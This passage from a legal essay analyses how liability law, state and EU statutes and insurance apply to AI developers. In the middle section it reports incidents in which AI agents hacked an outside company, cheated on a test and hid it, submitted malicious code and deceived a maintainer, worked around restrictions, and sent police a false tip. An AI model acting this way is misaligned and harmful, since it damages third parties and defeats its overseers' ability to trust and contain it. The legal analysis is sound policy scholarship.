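In most of these suits, the victim must identify which decision was careless, but the evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the judge should let the jury consider negligence without further proof of what the developer did wrong. The jury could still find for the developer.

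Product liability already has a rule of this kind. If the steering of a new car fails on an ordinary road, the driver can ask the jury to infer a defect without identifying the faulty part. Negligence has an older version, from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The court thought that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses without carelessness, so the warehouse owner had to explain the fall.

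The proposal would suit the Raines' case. They point out that deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, and they argue that a therapist or teacher who had sent the chatbot's messages would face prosecution. If the judge accepted that comparison, the jury could consider negligence without first choosing between the rules of May 2024, the hurried tests and the flagged messages. Some cases would still need a date, because a statute of repose runs from a particular act.

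Ramakrishnan pairs the rule with a wider duty of care. Negligence law often rejects claims for purely financial or emotional harm, but under this proposal courts would allow them when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The owner of the database that an OpenAI model hacked in July 2026 might need the wider duty to recover financial losses, and the rule to reach a jury without knowing how the model escaped.

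The most serious objection is that a shocking answer from a model may not show that its developer was careless. A falling barrel suggests carelessness because careful warehouse workers rarely drop barrels, but even careful developers do not yet know how to prevent every kind of bad behaviour in a model. A defender of the rule could reply that releasing a model with dangers nobody can control may itself be careless. That reply is convincing for catastrophic behaviour, but less so for a rare bad answer from a model that helps millions of people.

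The user's part in the conversation also makes the inference harder to draw. The driver whose steering failed must rule out other likely causes, such as a bad repair. A user can work for hours to get past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI would raise its misuse argument again here. The rule would work best where the user did nothing unusual.

Comparing a model with a human wrongdoer is also difficult because crimes and intentional torts usually depend on what the person meant. The California offence, for example, requires someone to act "deliberately". Judges would have to compare outward conduct alone, but the same sentence can be cruel from one speaker and clumsy sympathy from another. Jurors who have read a disturbing transcript may also tend to blame the developer whatever evidence of care it offers, which would bring the rule close to liability without fault.

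The malfunction rule would give little support to the claim that OpenAI should have reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A person who hears a threat and does nothing usually commits no crime or tort, so a chatbot's failure to report one doesn't resemble a serious human wrong. The allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida shooter fits the rule far better.

### When someone else runs the model

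OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models, wrote their instructions and ran them, so every allegation in the Raines' suit concerns one company. Often several parties share those tasks. Product law has long dealt with similar cases, where one business makes a part and another builds it into a finished product.

Under section 5 of the third Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. A supplier that sells a sound valve is not liable merely because a customer puts it in a badly designed boiler. The rule spares suppliers from inspecting every product their customers make.

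Suppose a start-up builds a homework app on a developer's hosted model. It writes the standing instructions and knows that its users are children, but adds no safeguards for a child in crisis. If the model behaves reasonably in other apps, the fault is in the app's design, and under the component rule the start-up is probably the liable party. If the model gives dangerous answers whatever instructions it receives, the model is a defective component. If the developer's engineers helped to adapt the model for the app, the developer may have participated substantially in the integration, as Garcia alleged of Google.

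Unlike a valve maker, the developer in this example still processes every conversation on its servers. A child's parents could therefore argue that both companies were careless at inference, the start-up in its instructions and the developer in its monitoring. The developer's defence would depend partly on what it could see. If it had promised business customers not to read their users' conversations, it would know less about those users than about its own chatbot's users, and a jury might expect less of it. But its automatic filters could still work without anyone reading the text.

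When a developer publishes weights, another company may run them on its own servers and sell access. That host performs each inference, chooses the filters and holds the logs, so claims over conduct at the time of use should be brought against the host. The developer can still face claims over training and release, and possibly over failing to warn hosts of a danger it discovered later. A company that only rents out computers, without knowing what its customers run on them, has a much weaker connection to the harm.

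Fine-tuning raises the question of whether a developer is liable after a later owner removes a safety feature. New York's highest court considered a similar question in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine and a worker was injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the factory had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. A developer whose open-weight model refuses to help with weapons could make the same argument about a user who trains the refusals away. The injured person would reply that the developer knew how easy this was, and that a safety feature any customer can remove in an hour might not be a reasonable design.

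The same court qualified the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, had learned that many customers were doing the same. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the dangers of modifying its product, even if the modification defeats a design defect claim. A developer that learns that fine-tuning weakens its model's safeguards could have a similar duty.

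Such a warning would help users who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on ordinary medical notes may do this without realising it, and would run new tests if the developer had told it to. A warning won't stop someone who removes the safeguards on purpose, and it cannot reach the strangers that person later hurts. Their claim against the developer has to be about the decision to publish the weights.

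Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without handing over the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains and runs the modified version on its own servers. Because the developer could check the examples, test the modified model and shut it down, it would have difficulty comparing itself to a manufacturer whose machine someone else had altered.

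## Safety duties that apply before anyone is hurt

The suits over Adam Raine, the Florida shooting and Tumbler Ridge were all filed after someone had died. If a developer skips the same safety tests but nothing goes wrong, nobody can sue it for negligence, because negligence requires an injury. A legislature can make skipping the tests a violation in itself, but it must then decide when the duty begins. California, New York and the European Union have chosen different moments.

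### Why courts usually wait

To sue in a US federal court, a person needs *standing*, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held that the other 6,332 could not claim damages, because TransUnion had not shown their files to anyone outside the company. Similarly, the developer of an unreleased model with dangerous abilities may have been careless, but the model has not yet affected anyone.

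The Court accepted that a person facing an imminent and substantial risk may ask for an order to prevent the harm, but the risks of a new model are rarely imminent for any particular person. Another rule, *ripeness*, keeps federal courts out of disputes that depend on events that may never happen. State courts have their own versions of both rules, and some are less strict.

Judges occasionally intervene before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. One justice added that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a court acts. That reasoning would help someone who fears an AI catastrophe, but people who fear an unreleased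 model can rarely be as specific as the villagers, who could name the chemicals, the mine and the way the site could fail. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about such suits.

A pending lawsuit will test what a court is willing to order after one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. The group seeks no money, only an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

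The advocacy group can cite a real hack, but the group was not the hack's victim. California's computer-access law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of a computer who suffers damage or loss, so OpenAI will probably dispute the group's right to sue. The group may also have to show that the conduct is likely to happen again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man whom police had choked, because he could not show that they would probably choke him again.

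A statute can remove these obstacles by giving enforcement to a public official, who does not need a personal injury to sue.

### When the statutory duties begin

The table sets out the main laws in the order in which their duties start.

| Law | Words that start the duty | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Before beginning to initially train a covered model" | Vetoed in 2024 | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if the breach posed an imminent threat to public safety |
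| EU AI Act, notice | Within two weeks after the compute threshold "is met or it becomes known that it will be met" | In force | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, other duties for the largest models | "placing on the market" | In force | The same |
| California SB 53 | "Before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model", with some duties for "internal use" | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
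| New York RAISE Act | Deployment, with some duties for internal use | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make it possible to shut the model down completely and write a safety protocol. More duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. The penalty would have been a share of the training cost, so the developer of the cheapest covered model would have risked about $10 million for a first breach.

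The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission. That notice can be due before training ends because, according to a recital, developers plan their computing in advance and so can know that they will exceed the threshold. The Act's other duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. For a model with systemic risk, these include testing it, reducing the risks, securing the weights and reporting serious incidents. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under them since August 2, 2026. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

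SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and can do so when a developer breaks its own framework, even if no one has been hurt.

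New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill. It defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a model, except for training and evaluation, and forbade deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of this with California's approach but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

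California added two laws in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Neither revives the shutdown requirement of SB 1047.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2025) announced a bill under which developers would submit information to the Energy Department before deployment. A 2026 House bill would set penalties by the day, up to $2 million for a violation and up to $20 million for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A thirty-day violation could therefore cost up to $60 million. SB 53 sets its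 maximum "per violation" without specifying how to count a breach that lasts for weeks, which leaves room for the dispute that arose in Illinois over fingerprint scans.

### Models that acted on outside systems

These triggers matter a great deal because, in several events in 2026, models caused trouble while developers or evaluators were testing them or using them internally.

The largest was the Hugging Face hack. Chris Painter, who heads the evaluation group METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. About 700 of them took part in the break-in, according to Liu. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

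In the same month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute found that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

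On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police objected to learning of the tip two months later, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

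Most existing American law fits these events badly. Product liability requires a sale or distribution, which an internal test lacks. Hugging Face could claim negligence if a court recognised its losses, but the software maintainer and the police seem to have lost little beyond time. Victims can sue under the main federal hacking law only for a violation, which requires intentional access, and no employee of either company seems to have intended any. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that agents could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The group suing OpenAI faces a related problem, because California's computer-access law punishes people who act "knowingly".

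For models above its compute threshold, SB 53's framework duty covers internal use. A company that promised to contain its agents during tests and failed could therefore owe a penalty even if no victim suffered a loss. The attorney general would have to find that promise in the company's own framework.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face agents hid their cheating from OpenAI during a test of hacking skill, not deception, so OpenAI may have had to report the incident, but it is unclear whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.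 The false police tip falls outside the definition because it deceived the police, not Anthropic.

SB 53 barely applies to the British test. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so lending Claude to the Institute was not a deployment. The test also wasn't Anthropic's internal use in any ordinary sense, and the model deceived a stranger, not its developer. The exclusion has a good purpose, since lawmakers want companies to let outsiders test their models before release, but it leaves a gap when a test involves someone who never agreed to take part.

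SB 1047 would have covered more. Its shutdown and security duties would have applied before training, so they would have covered any later test. It would also have required developers to report, within 72 hours, autonomous behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, whether or not the model had deceived its developer. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so it did not apply to any of the three.

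### The European research exemption

The events became the first real test of the AI Act's enforcement. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies in October how they test and contain their models, while lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

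The dispute is about Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market or go into service. A company can argue that testing an unreleased model's hacking skill falls within this exclusion, even if the test went badly wrong.

One of the Commission's possible answers is that Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", and the agents acted on real computers. But the Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment does not fit this definition well, because its developer never meant to test it outside. The argument is stronger for evaluations that Anthropic deliberately ran with live internet access.

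Another answer is that the exclusion covers work on models before they reach the market. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so it could hardly describe the July tip as research on an unreleased model. This argument would not be enough by itself, because a small model may fall below the threshold for the strictest duties.

The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the largest models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale and use. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run. On that reading, a developer that sells a model in Europe must have managed the dangers of building it. This seems a sensible way to give both articles some effect, but the duties would apply only once the developer put the model on the market. The guidelines do not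 bind courts, and no court has ruled on the point.

The timing also makes fines difficult, because the Hugging Face hack and the British test both took place in July and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2. The companies already had their duties in July, but they could object to a penalty that did not exist when they acted. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after August 2, such as not reporting a serious incident or not correcting a weakness in how the company contains its tests. Even then, the reporting duty might not apply, because the Act only counts an incident as serious if it has consequences such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

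### The Hawley–Murphy proposal

Hawley, who sponsors the AI LEAD Act and chairs the Senate subcommittee that heard Painter, announced a narrower bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy on September 29, 2026, the day before the hearing. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal hacking law. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes it as making companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced it.

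*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives a fuller account of the bill, with separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

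The developer test would suit the Hugging Face hack. A company that tests its agents' hacking skills can hardly deny knowing that they might hack, so the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not require that anyone sold the agent or that a person intended the break-in. The intent requirement is the main obstacle under current law. The bill would be harder to apply to the British test, because Anthropic built the model and the Institute ran it, and a court would have to decide how much each was responsible for containing it.

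The bill would still require a hack or an attempted one, so liability would attach at the time of use, although the developer may have been careless much earlier. A developer with poor safeguards would owe nothing if its agents behaved well. The bill also would not cover the false police tip, which was not a hack.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked the subcommittee to go further and let victims sue developers and deployers directly over attacks by AI agents. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft bill that would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

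### The case against early duties

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding creators liable was the best guarantee of safety. AI companies signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Officials who trust the threat of damages to keep AI safe have little reason to tell companies how to test models that have not hurt anyone.

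That view would be more convincing if existing law clearly covered the summer's events. Ohm thinks it may, through negligence and product liability claims and laws against unfair or deceptive practices, but expects years of confusing decisions first. Even Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence law, concludes that liability after the fact is not enough. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

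A better objection is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Under SB 1047, a developer would have written a safety protocol for a model that did not yet exist, and might have spent months preparing for dangers the finished model never had. This is a good reason not to require detailed predictions before training, but a weaker reason to drop duties that need no prediction, such as guarding the weights and being able to shut a model down. Those duties are also hard to add later. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, so a duty that started at release would have come too late.

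Training compute is also a crude measure of danger. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of the largest and most expensive models, while ignoring smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. The false police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models. Better training methods also let companies build more capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The AI Act partly addresses these problems. A developer whose model is above its threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does pose such a risk.

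Compliance takes money and time. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its heavier duties, and writing a framework costs little compared with a $100 million training run. Delay may matter more to the largest developers than paperwork. Liu reports that at the September hearing Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The argument about China is strongest against a rule that can hold back a model. SB 53 contains no such rule, since a company can publish its report on the day it deploys.

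A weakness of SB 53 is that it penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but largely leaves the company to decide how strict to be. A developer whose framework promised to cut off every test agent from the internet could be fined for one lapse, while a rival that promised only "appropriate" controls could argue that the same lapse did not break its framework.

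## How the choice changes spending on alignment

A developer that can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less will probably also try to reduce what it owes injured people. It can compare the damages it expects to pay with the cost of preventing the harm. Whether the law treats the harmful act as done at training, release or use affects that comparison if it changes which harms the developer pays for or how a court judges its care.

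### Thirty harms at $2 million each

Expected liability is the number of uses, multiplied by the chance of harm in each use and by the damages for each harm. A developer that cares only about money buys a safeguard if the safeguard reduces expected liability by more than it costs.

In a hypothetical case, people use a model 100 million times a year for three years. It injures someone once in every 10 million uses, and each injury costs the victim $2 million. That makes 30 injuries and $60 million in losses, without discounting later payments. Alignment training that costs $20 million would halve the risk and save the developer $30 million in damages, so the developer buys it.

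If every victim recovers in full, the developer has the same incentive to spend on alignment wherever the law places the wrongful act. It owes $60 million whether it did one wrong to 30 people by training or releasing the model, or 30 separate wrongs by giving each of them a harmful answer. A negligence rule also leads it to buy the alignment training, if courts judge care correctly. A careful company would have bought the training because it prevents more harm than it costs, so a developer that skipped it was careless whether the court looks at training, release or use.

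Deadlines for suing can change this result. If the deadline runs from release, people injured after it passes cannot sue, and the developer leaves them out when deciding how much to spend on alignment.

| Injuries victims can sue over | Liability without the training | Liability with it | Saving | Does the developer buy it for $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three years | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | Yes |
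| First two years | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | Indifferent |
| First year only | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |

The training prevents $30 million of harm in every row. Real statutes of repose last much longer than two years, so they matter mainly for weights that stay in use inside other companies' products. The saving also falls to $20 million if a third of the victims never sue, perhaps because they don't realise that a model was involved.

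Liability can also be too high. Fixed damages for each use, like those White Castle faced, can be many times the harm. A developer might then pay for safeguards that are not worth their cost, or withdraw a useful product.

In a negligence case, a victim normally has to show that the injury probably would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer omitted a safeguard that would have halved the risk, the odds are exactly even, so on a strict reading all 30 victims lose. Gabriel Weil has argued that AI models are so opaque that it is often hard to connect a missing test to a particular injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the rule when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely,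 and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. But a jury that drew this inference in all 30 cases would make the developer pay for 15 injuries that the safeguard would not have prevented.

### Patches and filters

The date at which a court judges care affects which safeguards a developer buys. Suppose a developer was careful at release and a year later discovers a $5 million patch that would halve the model's risk from then on. Over the next two years, the patch would prevent ten injuries that would cause $20 million in harm. If the court looks only at the release, the developer owes nothing for those injuries with or without the patch, so it has no financial reason to install it. A developer that had been careless at release would owe damages for later injuries, so it would have more reason to install the patch than the careful one.

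If the law judges care at each use, developers have a reason to keep fixing a model after release, because running it without an affordable patch is itself careless. Some American states impose duties to warn or repair after a sale, which have part of the same effect. So does the European directive's test of whether the manufacturer still controls the product.

A court that looks only at the day of the injury may create the opposite problem. A $5 million filter might stop five of the 30 injuries. Alignment training would still be worth its $20 million price, because it would halve the remaining 25 injuries and prevent $25 million of harm. But if the court treats a developer with a working filter as careful, the developer owes nothing for the 25 injuries and has no reason to buy the training.

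The court can avoid this by asking whether a careful company would have run such a badly trained model at all. That requires evidence about training methods, which jurors may find harder to follow than a list of ignored warnings. The difference matters for alignment because training can change the tendency that produces bad answers, while a filter only blocks the ones its designers expected.

The point at which liability attaches also determines which company weighs spending on alignment against expected liability. The economist Steven Shavell argued that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to systems that several companies build together, where any party that the law leaves out has too little reason to invest in preventing harm. In the paper's example, a human supervisor who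 approves an AI agent's last step can be held liable, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error cannot.

Moving liability to the developer may not increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is a theoretical study of a developer that sells other companies access to its model. In the study, making the developer liable directly increases spending on safety but also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the costs involved. In one version, the developer passes the liability on through higher access fees, and nobody's investment in safety changes.

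### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article, and it could be severe for AI because a single failure might cost more than any developer is worth. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows what each choice would cost a developer that must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful.

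| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected payment by the developer | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

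The comprehensive regime is best for society because it costs $200 million and removes $3.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer chooses the basic regime because it cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than liability without fault when paying full damages would bankrupt a developer. A careful developer may owe nothing under negligence, so it still has a reason to take care. Its lawyers can also tell managers that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy.

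His figures support this only in part. A developer that uses the basic regime and is sure to lose in court expects to spend $60 million in total. The advanced regime costs less if it gives the developer at least a 60 percent chance of winning. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million even if it guarantees victory, so a developer that cared only about money would not choose it under either rule.

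Ramakrishnan also warns that a company that already expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. For an AI developer, that could mean racing to build a more powerful model.

Treating the wrongful act as done at use instead of release does not help with any of this, because the developer's assets are about the same on both dates. A duty that applies before anyone is hurt at least lets a regulator collect while the company can still pay. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the sums in the table.

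### One occurrence or thirty

Insurance can pay victims when a developer cannot, but it also changes the developer's incentives. Liability policies usually set a limit for each *occurrence*, the event that triggers cover, and often leave the first part of each loss to the policyholder. The number of occurrences can therefore determine who pays. After September 11, 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center spent years in court over whether the two plane strikes counted as one occurrence or two.

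The next table uses the 30 injuries again. Under each policy, the developer pays the first $1 million of every occurrence, and the insurer pays the rest up to the limit. The figures leave out premiums and any annual cap.

| Limit per occurrence | Occurrences without the training | Developer pays without the training | Developer pays with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | One | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
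| $10 million | Thirty | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| $100 million | One | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| $100 million | Thirty | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |

The developer has a reason to spend $20 million on alignment training only in the first row. In the other rows, some or all of the benefit goes to the insurer.

Most American courts count occurrences by the cause of the losses, not by the number of victims. In *Michigan Chemical v. American Home Assurance* (1984), a company had mistakenly shipped a toxic flame retardant to a feed supplier, and contaminated feed harmed animals on many farms. A federal appeals court held that the number of occurrences depended on the number of mistaken shipments. By analogy, a flaw that a developer trained into a model and released could be one occurrence, however many people it injured. A policyholder seeking several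 policy limits would argue that each harmful answer was a new cause. The policy's wording would matter most, so an insurer could treat the release as one occurrence even if every victim's claim dates from a separate answer.

Henson finds in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that existing business insurance policies define "occurrence" narrowly and typically do not cover mental and emotional harm, which is central to many chatbot suits.

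An insurer that understood the developer's safety work could restore the incentive by charging less for a safer model, though this is hard to do. Insurance weakens a customer's own reasons for care, which economists call *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the problem is typically worse when the policy covers harm to other people, because customers who are insured against their own injuries still have a reason not to get hurt. The article also points out that insurers can only regulate as far as liability extends. If a deadline bars claims for harm a model does in its later years, the developer's insurer has no reason to care how the model behaves then.

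### Reasons not to look

Expected liability also depends on what a victim can prove, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan argues that this discourages companies from investigating their own models. A test result can help prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof of knowledge can lead to *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same reason to avoid investigating their products, but regulators can require them to run tests and report what they find. Such duties have only begun to take effect for AI.

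Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence, though, because the court asks what the company should have known. A developer that skips the tests its rivals run is taking a risk. Adam Raine's parents, for example, are suing OpenAI partly because they believe it tested too little. The temptation to avoid testing is strongest for research that goes beyond normal practice, which includes much of the work of discovering how a new model might misbehave. Nobody would blame a company for not running a test that no one else has invented, but a bad result could be used against the company.

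Ramakrishnan also thinks liability can favour the riskier form of release. A developer's logs may show that someone used its hosted model for a cyberattack, but if the attacker downloaded the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. In the invented case, if victims could prove only one claim in four after the developer published the weights, its expected liability would fall from $60 million to $15 million. Alignment training would then save only $7.5 million, so the developer would not pay $20 million for it.

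Dean Ball, a policy researcher, expects liability to be especially hard on open models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that negligence would in practice become liability without fault for a developer that publishes its weights, because a victim could always point to the tighter safeguards that a hosted model allows. Ball is probably right that such a developer will have difficulty defending its decision to publish, but it only has to defend that decision if the victim can identify the model. A company deciding how to release a model would have to weigh this difficulty against the chance that investigators can't trace an attack to its model.

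Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to reduce the incentive to hide risks, but doubts that any such changes would be enough. Developers could owe extra damages if they fail to discover or disclose harm, or if they do not hire independent evaluators. After certain catastrophes, directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired evaluators or had ignored a precaution that a comparable developer used. The extra damages would have to be large. If victims can prove one claim in four, a court would need to multiply damages by four to bring the expected liability back to $60 million.

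Other rules discourage safety work directly. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines how speech law affects the design of language models. Libel of a public figure and some other wrongs depend on what the defendant knew, so a company might avoid finding out what its model says. When people correct a model during fine-tuning, they reduce harmful answers but also create evidence that the company knew about them. To avoid liability for negligence, a developer might rely on standard warnings not to trust the answers rather than improve them. Or it might build a model that says only flattering things about people, which could hide true information about a sexual predator.

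The same paper finds a similar problem in Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for content that others created. How far the law covers AI is unsettled. A company whose system copies dangerous text word for word from other websites might keep the protection, while one that fine-tunes its model to avoid such text might lose it.

Their solution is to make a developer liable for AI libel only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing false statements, regardless of what the company or its model knew. A company that followed them would have a *safe harbour*, meaning protection from suits. This would reward human feedback instead of penalising it. But somebody has to write the list of practices and keep it up to date, and a developer would gain little by doing more than the list requires. The problem they describe may also be smaller than it looks,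 because a company can't easily remain ignorant once a victim has written to it, as Robby Starbuck did to Google.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil would remove the question of care by applying *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusual and very dangerous activities, and *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A court that adopted the rule would not need to judge care at training, release or use, so the developer would have the same reason to pay for alignment training, filters and patches whichever date the court chose. The date would still matter for deadlines.

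The main argument for strict liability concerns how much of an activity people do, not how carefully they do it. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges would call that negligent. If the driver had to pay for every accident, he would consider whether the view was worth the risk. Weil argues that negligence law similarly cannot hold a developer liable for harm that no known precaution would have prevented, even if the developer should not have released the model at all.

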